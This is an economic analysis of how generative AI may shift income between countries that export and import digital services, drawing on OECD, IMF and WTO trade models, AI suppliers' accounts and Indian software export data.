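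In a numerical example of their model, labour earns 60% of world income and there are three units of capital for each unit of labour. If the technology cuts labour's share to 50%, world output rises by about 12%, but pay for labour falls by about 7%. The exporting country's terms of trade and income fall by the same 7%, even though every market is competitive and no AI supplier overcharges. With more than about six units of capital for each unit of labour, the same technology would raise pay, because output would grow enough to outweigh the fall in labour's share.

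Workers' loss may not last, because capital also becomes more profitable, so people invest more and the extra capital raises wages. In the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this may not happen if land or natural resources are scarce, since their owners can take the gains instead.

They also doubt that the market for AI will be competitive. An AI system is expensive to create and cheap to copy, so one firm can serve a very large market, and it needs high profits to recover its initial costs. They warn that the countries where these firms are based could become "superstar countries" that collect most of the gains. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution does this between countries.

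### Open-weight models and competition

The argument against these worries is that buyers have many suppliers to choose from. They can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. The best of these come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest commercial models. Athey and Scott Morton themselves say that open models and competitors that quickly catch up with the leaders could limit prices.

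Suppose an open-weight model could handle the Cebu firm's complaints for $8 of rented computing, and switching to it would cost another $4 per contract. No supplier could then charge more than $12, even if nobody in Cebu could still do the work. By Brazil's thresholds, that price is low enough for adoption to raise value added in exporting firms, but too high for it to do so in local services.

A delay of a few months matters more for some jobs than for others. Routine work such as matching invoices may not need the newest model, so a leading supplier could charge little extra. When a new model can do something no earlier one could, its supplier may face no competition until others catch up. Exporters of advanced software work may therefore pay more for AI, relative to what it saves them, than call centres do. Exporters also need their governments, and the suppliers' governments, to let them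 use the models.

Competition between AI suppliers doesn't guarantee that an exporting country keeps the saving. The Cebu firm's rivals and the Texan retailer can use cheap agents too. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the AI supplier's markup falls as entering its market becomes easier. But domestic firms also compete away their gains, and the lasting profit goes to foreign owners of intellectual property.

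### What AI suppliers earned in 2026

The effective prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market listing showed what one large supplier earned. According to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72.

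The rise could mean that Anthropic had gained pricing power, or that its systems had become cheaper to run. The later fall came mainly from $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. This spending contributed to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Third-quarter costs also included about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without the donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, or about 8% of its revenue.

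OpenAI made a large loss in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be earning monopoly profits from its customers. Customers also seem to switch providers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to better models from OpenAI.

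An economist can't calculate the supplier's share of the saving from these accounts. Computing costs include training new models as well as serving customers, so handling one more batch of complaints costs less than the totals suggest, by an unknown amount. The accounts also omit what the customers' staff would have cost. Calculating the share for a single industry would require the fee for each finished job, the wages it replaced and the supplier's cost of doing it.

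Today's low prices may not last. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that about $441 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts can't be cancelled. While that capacity stands idle, the company has a reason to sell it cheaply. But it has to earn the money back over several years, and by then some customers may have lost the staff who used to do the work.

Chips are another reason fees might stay high. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although much better chips have come out since. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) raises a similar concern that a handful of companies may come to dominate cloud services. If computing stays scarce, the fee on the Cebu contract could remain well above $5 even with many AI suppliers, because they would all be paying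 the same few owners of chips and data centres.

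## Which countries sell and buy the exposed services

The loss in the income formula depends on net exports, but most published comparisons of countries use gross exports. Filippucci and colleagues calculated the share of each country's exports that comes from the five sectors most exposed to AI: finance, IT and information services, professional and technical services, publishing and broadcasting, and telecommunications. The share is about three quarters for Luxembourg, about 40% for the United Kingdom, Ireland and Israel, and nearly 30% for India.

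A task counts as exposed if a worker could do it at least 50% faster with AI. Human raters judged this for each task in a database of American jobs, based on what language models could do in 2023. They rated 52% of the tasks in IT services and 48% in finance as exposed. Models have improved a lot since then, so these percentages are probably too low now, but IT and finance are probably still among the most exposed industries.

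The export shares come from 2019 trade tables, which predate much of the recent growth in computer services. They also leave out imports. The same five sectors make up about three quarters of Luxembourg's imports and 40% of Ireland's, so both countries pay less for much of what they import when these services get cheaper.

### Exports, imports and the difference

The WTO publishes more recent export and import figures for digitally delivered services. This category is wider than the OECD's five sectors and includes royalties, for example. The table below uses the WTO's figures for 2025 and lists the largest net sellers relative to GDP first.

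| Economy | Exports, $bn | Imports, $bn | Net exports, $bn | Exports as % of all exports | Exports as % of GDP | Net exports as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 141 | 103 | +38 | under 90 | 141 | +38 |
| United Kingdom | 552 | 264 | +288 | 43 | 14 | +7 |
| Israel | 75 | at most 29 | at least +46 | at least 42 | 12 | at least +7 |
| India | 328 | 125 | +203 | 38 | 8 | +5 |
| United States | 815 | 490 | +325 | 24 | 3 | +1 |
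| Philippines | 24 | about 19 | about +5 | at least 17 | 5 | about +1 |
| Germany | 308 | 297 | +11 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Ireland | 463 | 466 | −3 | 54 | 66 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | at most 24 | 33 | −9 or lower | at most 6 | at most 2 | about −1 or lower |
| Japan | 127 | 178 | −51 | 13 | 3 | −1 |
| Costa Rica | at most 24 | at most 29 | – | – | – | – |
| Sri Lanka | at most 24 | at most 29 | – | – | – | – |

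Some figures are marked "at most" or "at least" because the WTO lists only the 30 largest traders. The smallest exporter on its list sells $24 billion and the smallest importer buys $29 billion, so Costa Rica and Sri Lanka sell less than $24 billion and buy less than $29 billion. The GDP shares are approximate because they use rounded 2025 GDP figures, such as $31 trillion for the United States, $4 trillion each for the United Kingdom and India, $700 billion for Ireland and $100 billion for Luxembourg.

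The United States sells the most exposed services, more than twice as much as India, but its surplus in them is only about 1% of GDP. India's surplus is smaller in dollars but five times as large relative to its economy. That surplus also pays for about two thirds of India's $308 billion goods deficit, which includes its oil imports. A price fall would therefore matter much more to India.

Among the Gulf states, Saudi Arabia is a net buyer, but the United Arab Emirates is a small net seller, with exports of $33 billion and imports of at most $29 billion.

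The Philippine import figure of $19 billion is an estimate. It assumes that about half of the country's $38 billion of services imports were digitally delivered, as is the case worldwide. The export figure is uncertain too. AMRO, an organisation that monitors East and South-East Asian economies, reports that outsourcing brought in about 64% of the country's services exports in 2024. That would be roughly $33 billion, compared with the WTO's figure of $24 billion for all digitally delivered services a year later. With the higher figure, the Philippine surplus would be about 3% of GDP instead of 1%.

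These figures also don't add up worldwide. Every export is another country's import, yet the WTO's world total is $5.26 trillion for exports and $4.37 trillion for imports. The gap of about $0.9 trillion is as large as the gap for all commercial services, so the missing imports seem to be mostly digital ones. If every country's imports were raised by about 20% to close the gap, Germany's surplus of $11 billion would become a deficit of about $50 billion, while India would still have a surplus of nearly $180 billion.

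### Profits that leave Ireland and Luxembourg

Ireland's digital exports come partly from the European headquarters of Meta, Google and other technology companies, according to *Digital shipments account for more than two-thirds of global services exports* in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. Much of the profit from these exports belongs to foreign shareholders.

Suppose an American software company sells subscriptions to European customers from Dublin. Out of each $100 of sales, the Dublin subsidiary pays $15 in wages and $40 in royalties to its American parent. The royalties count as an Irish import, so Ireland's net exports are $60. The remaining $45 is profit, and the Irish government takes 15% of it, or $6.75. Irish workers and the Irish government therefore receive only $21.75 of the $60, and the other $38.25 belongs to the parent company.

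Suppose the price of the subscription and the royalty both fall by 30%. Net exports fall by $18, which is Ireland's loss according to the income formula. But if wages stay the same, the subsidiary's profit falls from $45 to $27 and the tax on it from $6.75 to $4.05, so Ireland loses only $2.70. The parent company bears the other $15.30.

Ireland's GDP includes the profits that foreign owners earn there, so its statistics office also publishes modified gross national income, which removes much of the distortion that multinationals cause. In recent years this measure has been a little over half of GDP.

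Ireland's net position is also unstable. In 2025 its digital exports grew by 8% and its imports by 18%, which turned a surplus of roughly $34 billion into a deficit of $3 billion, a swing of about 5% of GDP. Irish workers' dependence on these services is unlikely to have changed that much. A multinational can cause a swing like this by moving a patent from one subsidiary to another, or by changing the royalties its subsidiaries pay each other.

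Luxembourg's digital exports are larger than its GDP. This is possible because exports count total sales abroad, while GDP counts only the value added in the country. If a fund company in Luxembourg collects $100 in fees from foreign investors and pays $70 to an asset manager in London, Luxembourg exports $100 and imports $70. Even net digital exports, at 38% of GDP, overstate what residents could lose, because foreign banks and asset managers own many of the fund companies, and nearly half of the people who work in Luxembourg live in France, Belgium or Germany and take their wages home.

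Both countries' governments would still lose tax revenue, and they collect much of it from a few companies. A fall in these companies' profits could therefore affect public budgets more than household incomes.

### Sales that never count as trade

Trade statistics understate foreign sales by the countries where multinationals are based, because they leave out what these companies sell through their subsidiaries abroad. Filippucci and colleagues cite an estimate that sales through these subsidiaries are nearly double the services trade recorded as crossing borders.

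The hidden imports are the software, research and know-how that a subsidiary gets from its parent without a recorded sale. Filippucci and colleagues estimate them by multiplying the share of a sector's value added that foreign-owned firms produce by the share that goes to software, data, research and other intangible capital. If these shares were 40% and 35% in a country's IT services, hidden imports would be 14% of the sector's value added. In finance, IT and telecommunications, their estimates range from 11% to 17%. These are upper limits, because the method treats all the income from a subsidiary's intangible capital as a payment to its foreign parent.

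The true American surplus is therefore probably larger than $325 billion. Countries where American companies sell through subsidiaries, including Germany and Japan, buy more than the table shows. When prices fall, a German firm saves the same amount whether it buys from California or from an American subsidiary in Munich. But because of these subsidiaries, American shareholders bear part of the loss if the German IT sector's revenue falls.

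### What a sector label hides

Countries that export the same amount of "business services" can face very different risks from AI. AMRO reports that contact centres in the Philippines brought in 83% of the outsourcing industry's $38 billion of revenue in 2024 and employed 89% of its 1.8 million workers. That is about $20,000 of revenue per worker, compared with about $33,000 in the rest of the industry. Much of the work in contact centres is answering routine questions, which AI can increasingly do without a person.

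The OECD's five sectors don't include contact centres, because international classifications put them under administrative and support services. A Philippine export share calculated like those for India and Israel would therefore miss most of the industry. The exposure scores for India and the Philippines are also less reliable than those for Europe, because Filippucci and colleagues lacked detailed data on the jobs in each industry and used scores from countries with similar incomes instead.

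Britain's exports include insurance, legal advice and fund management. AI can draft an insurance policy, but the customer is paying for a promise that a licensed company with enough capital will cover a loss. Insurers may need fewer people to write policies, and competition may force them to pass on some of the saving, but premiums also have to cover claims. Patent royalties depend even less on the cost of office work. The OECD finds that Israel's digital exports are concentrated in computer services. These include specialised products, which are harder to replace than routine programming, but a country that depends so heavily on one service has little to offset a fall in its price.

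*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could take over a substantial part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. The model rated clerical work as exposed even in low-income countries, mostly to technology that replaces workers. Professional and analytical work was more often exposed to technology that helps workers. The model's explanations suggest that tasks are harder to automate when they depend on local knowledge or trusted relationships, though such explanations are weak evidence of causes. The scores carry information, since adding them improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 European countries, with each country left out when fitting its prediction.

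The Atlas gives low-income countries low scores partly because their firms lack digital records and connected systems. In those countries, 43% of tasks would be exposed under American conditions but are not exposed locally. The lack of digital systems protects a bookkeeper in Colombo who works for local shops much more than one who works for a dentist in Ohio, because the dentist's records are already digital and the dentist can buy the software directly.

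### Sellers that adopt AI, sellers that don't, and buyers

Filippucci and colleagues also estimate AI adoption, defined narrowly as intensive use in a firm's core business. In 2024 it was about 7% of firms in Ireland, 6% in the United States, 4% on average across the OECD and 0.2% in Mexico. For countries with comparable official surveys, including the EU members, Israel and the United States, they average the survey results with predictions based on income, internet use, research spending, education and data centres. For the others, including Britain, Japan and Costa Rica, they use only the predictions. Adoption has grown quickly since then, so the ranking of countries is more useful than the levels.

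| Group | Economies |
|---|---|
| Net sellers with high adoption | United Kingdom, Israel, India, United States, Luxembourg |
| Net sellers with low adoption | Philippines, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka |
| Net buyers | Japan, Saudi Arabia, Germany, Ireland |

India is the hardest country to classify as a high or low adopter of AI. Its adoption rate is 0.04% of firms under the prediction method, but about 50% above the American rate, or 9.3%, in several business surveys. Filippucci and colleagues calculate results for both figures and mostly discuss the higher one. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the two figures probably describe different firms. India has millions of small businesses that hardly use computers and contribute little to its services exports. Its large software exporters are more like the companies that answer international surveys, so this section counts India as a high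 adopter. If those exporters turned out to be slow to adopt AI, India would lose more dollars than any other low-adopting seller.

The evidence for the low adopters is thinner. Costa Rica's adoption rate is a prediction, and an online OECD survey of employers puts the country much closer to the United States. Multinationals also run many of its service centres and can bring in their own AI systems, even if other Costa Rican firms don't use AI. Sri Lanka isn't one of the 76 countries in the OECD model, which includes it in a "rest of the world" group with very small assumed productivity gains. It sells software and accounting work abroad, but it may be only a small net seller of digital services as a whole. The Philippines is in the model, but its results are unpublished, and its classification as a low adopter is based mainly on its income level.

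Germany is among the buyers because its recorded surplus is tiny and it buys a lot through foreign companies' subsidiaries. Ireland is among them only because it ran a $3 billion deficit in 2025. The year before, it would have been grouped with the sellers with high adoption, though the change of group would have meant little to people living there.

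## What trade models predict for each group of countries

A country's surplus in exposed services shows how much its income depends on their price. AI's effect on that income also depends on how productive the country's own firms become and on what its competitors do. Trade models combine these effects. In the central scenario from Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person over ten years. After ten years, a country at the bottom of that range is about 1% richer than it would have been without AI, and one at the top is about 10% richer.

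### From tasks to incomes

The calculation begins with a multiplication for each industry in each country:

productivity gain = gain on an exposed task × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms using AI

The first number is 30% everywhere, the average of the three most precise results from experiments that compared people working with and without AI. Gains in the wider set of experiments ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The second number comes from the 2023 task ratings. In the central scenario, tasks that need extra software built on top of a language model also count as exposed, which raises the exposed share of a country's tasks from between 20% and 40% to between 30% and 60%.

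In IT services, the share without the extra software is 52%, so a rise of 40 percentage points in adoption would raise productivity by about 6% (30% × 52% × 40%). In farming, the gain would be closer to 1%.

For the third number, Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at 80% of firms. The slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the central one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. Every country follows the same curve but starts from its own adoption rate in 2024, when about 6% of American firms and 1% of Chilean firms used AI in their core business. In the fast scenario, adoption rises by 57 percentage points in the United States and 28 in Chile over ten years, so the gap between them widens.

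A small difference in the starting adoption figure can therefore greatly change a country's result. India gains between 0.4 and 1 point a year across the three scenarios, one of the best results in the G20, but only because Filippucci and colleagues use their high estimate of Indian adoption, 9.3% of firms. On the mobile phone curve, that share grows to nearly 70% in ten years. Their low estimate, 0.04%, grows to only about 2%, which would leave India with almost no productivity gain of its own.

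The productivity gains then go into a model of 76 countries with 45 industries each. An industry that becomes more productive lowers its price, so customers at home and abroad save money and buy more from it. In the model, workers can move to other industries in the same country, but machines and buildings stay where they are, and everyone who wants a job has one. After solving for the new prices and sales, Filippucci and colleagues multiply each country's income gain by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts. A third of every gain they report therefore comes from this multiplier.

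### Gains for sellers and buyers

Net sellers with high adoption gain the most. The United States and Luxembourg are near the top of the range, and Britain and Israel gain about 0.8 points a year. Most of the gain comes from their own firms' higher productivity. Their sales abroad also grow slightly, because their prices fall more than their rivals'.

Mexico and Colombia are among the countries that gain least. They adopt AI slowly and rely more on manufacturing, which language models affect less. Cheaper imports add 1% to 1.5% to their incomes over the decade, about as much as their whole net gain. Their own productivity growth adds a little more, but they lose about the same amount when faster adopters take some of their sales. Cheaper imports make up more than half of the total gain in several Latin American countries, and up to half in Central and Eastern Europe.

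Luxembourg and Ireland gain far more from cheaper imports, about 3% to 4% over the decade, because they trade heavily and buy many exposed services. But cheaper imports are a smaller part of their total gain, since their own firms also adopt AI quickly.

Learning from suppliers could help countries that are slow to adopt AI. A Mexican retailer that buys from an American logistics firm, for example, may copy the firm's AI system. When Filippucci and colleagues set the strength of this effect to match how patented ideas spread between countries, it made little difference. As an illustration rather than an estimate, they then made it about six times stronger, enough for Latin American adoption to grow as fast as in the slowest EU countries. Mexico's gain tripled and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rose by 40% to 90%, but the ranking of countries barely changed.

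Predictions are least certain for net sellers with low adoption, since there are no published results for the Philippines or Sri Lanka. Under the income formula, if digital services became 10% cheaper and Philippine firms didn't adopt AI, a surplus of 1% to 3% of GDP would mean a loss of roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of GDP over the decade. A price fall of that size would do little harm unless people lose their jobs.

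### What a country loses by not adopting

Filippucci and colleagues also tested whether a country could benefit from other countries' cheaper exports without adopting AI itself. They reran the model for each country, assuming that it didn't adopt AI and every other country did. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3% over the decade. It paid less for imports, but its firms lost sales at home and abroad to cheaper rivals, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a shorter account of the work, *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, they conclude that countries can't "free ride" on adoption elsewhere.

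In Britain and Israel, the competitiveness effect alone caused a loss of about 0.2 points a year, a quarter of what they gain in the central scenario. Cheaper imports offset some of this loss. After all the effects, Luxembourg still gained 0.03 points and Ireland 0.14.

The experiment also produced large competitiveness losses in Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia, which sell oil and minerals. AI raises productivity in mining only slightly, but oil buyers switch suppliers over small price differences, so a rival with slightly lower costs can win many customers. AI could therefore reduce Saudi Arabia's income from oil, its main export, even though the country is a net buyer of knowledge services.

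These losses depend on the assumed elasticities of substitution. If one country doesn't adopt AI while others do, its prices differ much more from its rivals', and the size of its loss depends on how readily buyers switch. The elasticities matter little when every country adopts AI, because prices then fall in most places at once. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the estimate of 0.2.

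### Worse terms of trade, higher income

In high-adopting countries, real income can rise even as the terms of trade worsen, as it did for the adopting seller in the earlier worked example. Export prices fall because these countries' firms produce more with the same staff, but the extra output outweighs the loss from lower prices.

A seller that doesn't adopt AI gets the same lower price without the extra output. A fall in a country's terms of trade is therefore little guide to how it is doing unless we also know its productivity. In the central scenario, Luxembourg's export and import prices both fall by about 7.5%, so its terms of trade hardly change, yet it is one of the biggest winners.

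### Why the IMF and WTO get different numbers

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built to study economic policy. The model has only a few regions and three broad industries, but it tracks investment, interest rates and exchange rates year by year. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects trade and GDP to 2040. Nova News, a South African outlet, reported that the WTO's projected gains are about 14% for richer countries and 8% for poorer ones if the digital divide persists.

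| | OECD, central scenario | IMF, high productivity | IMF, low productivity | WTO, no catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 2025–2040 |
| Outcome | Real income per person | GDP | GDP | GDP |
| Largest gain, points a year | 0.95 (top OECD country) | 0.5 (United States) | 0.2 (United States) | 0.9 (high-income economies) |
| Smallest gain, points a year | 0.1 (bottom OECD country) | 0.2 ("rest of the world", mainly low-income countries) | 0.1 ("rest of the world", mainly low-income countries) | 0.5 (poorer economies) |

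The gap between countries is much wider in the OECD model than in the IMF's, mostly because of how each measures readiness for AI. In the IMF model, Cerutti and colleagues scale each region's productivity gain by an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, about twice the 0.35 for low-income countries. In the OECD model, Filippucci and colleagues start from the share of firms using AI, which is about thirty times higher in the United States than in Mexico. Neither measure is a good guide to the readiness of an outsourcing firm in Manila, which may have much better software and connections than the average Philippine business.

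The size of the gains depends on how much AI raises American productivity, and economists disagree about that. Acemoglu (2025) expects an increase of about 0.7% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel (2024) expect 6.8%. They use the same method, but Acemoglu assumes AI will be worth using for 4.6% of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume 30%. Cerutti and colleagues chose American productivity gains of 1.5% and 4.3% for their low and high scenarios, and the WTO used Aghion and Bunel's work.

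The models also differ in how readily buyers switch between countries. In the IMF model, the elasticity for AI-intensive products is 0.6, so a seller whose price is 10% above its rivals' loses only about 6% of its sales. In the OECD model the elasticity is above one, so a country that falls behind loses more sales. The low elasticity in the IMF model hurts successful adopters, because they can't win enough customers from rivals to make up for their lower prices. Cerutti and colleagues' headline figures don't show this because they measure GDP, which excludes losses from the terms of trade.

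In the IMF model, AI makes the dollar fall in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. This happens because AI raises productivity more in services that are mostly not traded, such as education and health care, than in traded goods and services taken together, which makes those local services cheaper. American products would become cheaper for Filipino buyers, for example, but Filipino accountants would become more expensive for American clients.

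The WTO projects the largest growth in trade, 34% to 37% by 2040 compared with a world without AI. About half of this comes from lower trade costs, which the OECD model holds constant. There is some evidence that AI can lower these costs. After eBay introduced machine translation, American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% in quantity and 13.1% in revenue, so the average price fell by about 4%. Better translation could bring new customers to an accountant in Vietnam, but it could also erode the advantage that English gives India and the Philippines.

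The rest of the trade growth comes from higher productivity and from a new industry, AI services, which reaches about 2% of world output by 2040. A few regions produce most of these services and export them to everyone else. If poorer countries fail to catch up, low-income countries' exports grow by 24%, compared with about 36% in high-income countries. Better digital infrastructure and policies raise the low-income figure to 30%. These figures cover export volumes and values, but not how much of the money stays in the country.

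Access to AI also matters in the IMF model. When Cerutti and colleagues assume that export restrictions or a lack of chips halve the productivity gains in emerging and low-income countries other than China, GDP in those countries is about 1 point lower after ten years, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries.

### Older models and their warnings

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022), the main forerunner of these models, predicts worse outcomes for poorer countries than they do. It models AI as machines that are close substitutes for workers. Rich countries use more of these machines because their wages are higher, so they gain more when the machines improve. Investors also move money to rich countries, and GDP in the poorer country falls for a time. If the machines replace only unskilled workers and the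 poorer country mainly exports what those workers make, its terms of trade and GDP can fall permanently.

The OECD model leaves out both causes of this decline. In that model, investment can't move between countries, and AI makes everyone in an industry more productive without replacing any particular group. A country that sells call-centre work may be more like the poorer country in Alonso and colleagues' model than like Britain in the OECD's. In a 2024 World Bank paper, Yan Liu warned of "premature de-professionalization", in which poorer countries stop moving into professional services at a lower level of income than rich countries did.

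Other economists were more hopeful. The WTO's *The impact of digital technologies on developing countries' trade* (2020) projected that robots, AI and online platforms would add 2 percentage points a year to world trade growth up to 2030, and 2.5 points to developing countries' trade growth. It found no sign that production would move back to rich countries. It also projected that services would exceed a quarter of world trade by 2030, and their share had already reached about 28% in 2025. But most of the growth so far came while people still did the work, so it is weak evidence about what happens when AI does it.

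### How the assumptions bias the results

The OECD and IMF models both assume full employment. Filippucci and colleagues justify this by noting that their model covers ten years, and most people who lose a job find another within a few. The assumption raises every country's estimated gain, and it matters most for countries that sell knowledge services and whose displaced workers would earn much less elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, a country lost about 1.75% of GDP when a quarter of its knowledge workers found no other work. That loss is nearly six times what the median OECD country gains over a decade by relying on other countries' AI.

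The OECD model assumes that AI suppliers make no profits. Firms that use AI keep or pass on the whole saving, and no fee goes abroad. Filippucci and colleagues think this is reasonable as long as competition keeps AI cheap. If foreign suppliers kept 15% of the saving, a country that gains 0.5 points a year from its own productivity in the model would gain about 0.43 instead. The model understates the gain for the United States, which receives many of these fees.

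The 30% gain on each task comes from experiments that mostly tested people working with an assistant. Agents now finish many software tasks on their own, so 30% is probably too low for that work. It may be too high for jobs where staff must check every result, and many companies have struggled to get beyond trials. On balance, the figure probably understates how far the price of software and routine support will fall.

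A higher figure widens the gap between adopters and non-adopters. Britain or India gets larger productivity gains, and a seller that doesn't adopt AI loses more because its competitors' prices fall further.

The 2023 exposure ratings also understate what AI can do now, even in the version that counts extra software. Routine work that raters thought needed a person may now be exposed, and the ratings don't cover robots. The understatement is probably largest for countries that sell work just outside the five most exposed sectors, such as the Philippines with its contact centres.

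**Adoption at the speed of the internet.** Official surveys show that business use of AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. If it continued along that path, about 60% of firms would use AI in their core business after ten years, as in the fast scenario. That scenario therefore now looks more realistic than the central one. In it, productivity gains across the OECD range from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points a year. The top of that range is within the 1 to 1.5 points a year that computers and the internet added to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005.

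Multinationals might also move customer service back to their home countries once AI can do most of it. The OECD model includes this only when it happens because service firms in those countries become cheaper. It leaves out cases such as an American bank closing its Manila centre and running the software itself, so its results are too favourable to sellers of outsourced work.

### If AI takes over most of the work

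Some forecasts assume much larger effects. Goldman Sachs projected in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth through 2033, and McKinsey's global estimates range from 0.5 to 3.4 points a year through 2040. Korinek and Juelfs (2023) consider a future in which human labour might become redundant. These studies don't trace how trade would distribute the gains among countries, and none of the trade models above simulates automation on that scale.

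Suppose 80% of the tasks in IT services were exposed to AI, 60% of firms used it, and it cut the cost of exposed tasks by 80%. By the OECD formula, the industry's costs would fall by about 38%, compared with 6% in the earlier example. If prices fell as much, and business customers responded as weakly as Filippucci and colleagues assume (an elasticity of at most 0.2), they would buy about 10% more and spend 32% less. After a 6% price cut, they would spend only 5% less.

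Exporters would hardly notice a 5% fall spread over ten years, because trade in digital services grew by 10% in 2025 alone. A 32% fall would cancel about four years of growth at that rate, and the industry would need about a third less labour and equipment. The assumption that everyone finds another job would then matter far more.

If the price of all digital services fell 38% and neither country adopted AI, the income formula gives a direct loss of 0.4% to 1.2% of GDP for the Philippines and about 2% for India. These are upper limits on the direct loss, because exports shrink as the price falls, but they don't include any income lost through unemployment. Japan, with a digital services deficit of about 1% of GDP, would gain only about 0.4% of GDP from cheaper imports. Even for a net buyer, most of the possible gain from AI comes from using it at home.

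## Evidence from India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka

Trade models estimate what could happen over ten years. India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka have exported knowledge services throughout the first years of generative AI, so their results are an early check on those estimates. India's software exports grew by 8.2% in its latest financial year, while Sri Lanka's earnings from IT and outsourcing reportedly fell by 15.5% in the first nine months of 2026. The Philippine figures are from 2024 and mainly show how much the country has at stake. Nearly all of these figures measure revenue, not prices.

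### What India sold in 2025-26

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, surveys software exporters every year. In September 2026 it put their exports at $221.4 billion for 2025-26, the financial year that ended in March. The table's breakdown for that year comes from Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026), and the figures for the two earlier years come from the RBI's tables.

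| Exports, $bn | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Growth in 2024-25 | Growth in 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 | 5% | 12% |
| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 23% | −6% |
| BPO | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 11% | 0.4% |
| Engineering | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 12% | 11% |
| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 | 7% | 8% |

Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), a Chinese business article, cites 12% growth in IT services and almost none in BPO as a sign that AI is moving India out of routine work and into more valuable services. The growth rates are correct, but a year earlier BPO grew faster, by 11% compared with 5% for IT services. Over the two years together, IT services grew by 17% and BPO by 12%, a much smaller gap.

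The BPO category also gives little detail about the kind of work involved. In 2024-25 about three quarters of it was "other BPO services", where the RBI puts companies that can't split their revenue by activity. Among the activities it lists, finance, accounting and bookkeeping grew from $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion that year, so AI had not yet cut India's revenue from the work that the Manila firm does. Medical transcription and document management fell from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion. Speech recognition could explain that drop, but so could a few companies moving into the "other" group.

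Survey error is another reason for caution. The RBI contacted 7,569 companies, and the 2,363 that replied accounted for about 89% of estimated exports. The RBI estimated the remaining 11%, roughly $24 billion, which is more than the year's growth of $16.7 billion. The growth is still probably real, because the exports that companies reported rose by about 7%.

American clients bought 11% more than the year before, in dollars, and European clients about 5% more. The survey also shows a shift in how Indian companies serve clients. Earnings from staff who travel to the client's country fell from $19.0 billion to $18.4 billion, while sales by Indian companies' foreign offices, which aren't part of the $221.4 billion, rose from $13.9 billion to $17.9 billion.

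### Why Nasscom's total is larger

In *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the industry association Nasscom estimated exports of $246 billion for the same year. Most of the difference comes from those foreign offices, because Nasscom counts the worldwide business of Indian software companies.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2018) reconciled its total for 2016-17 with Nasscom's. It put exports from India at $97.1 billion and sales by foreign subsidiaries at $23.4 billion, which together came within 3% of Nasscom's $117 billion. Adding the same two categories for 2025-26 gives $239.3 billion, also within 3% of Nasscom's estimate.

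Nasscom made that estimate in February, before the financial year had ended. In November, Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) gave Nasscom's export total as $264.4 billion, up 13% on the year before. That is $25 billion above the RBI's wider total. The foreign offices don't account for the gap, so Nasscom presumably also counts some work that the survey misses.

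Nasscom and the RBI also classify the work differently. Nasscom puts revenue from engineering and research services at $63 billion, while the RBI puts engineering exports at $12 billion. Nasscom's figure includes sales within India, but these are unlikely to account for a fivefold gap. Much of what Nasscom calls engineering probably appears in the RBI's figures as IT services, or not at all.

A second RBI series, compiled for the balance of payments from reports by banks, software parks and Nasscom, shows software exports rising 12.8% to $203.7 billion. All the sources show India's exports growing, by between 5.6% (Nasscom's February estimate) and 13%.

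### Why the large outsourcers did worse

India's ten largest listed IT companies, including Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, increased their combined revenue by 3.6% in 2025-26, to $93.3 billion. Business Standard compares this with the industry's 12.8% growth in balance of payments data. The gap is half as large if the RBI's survey is used instead, but even by that measure the companies grew less than half as fast as the industry.

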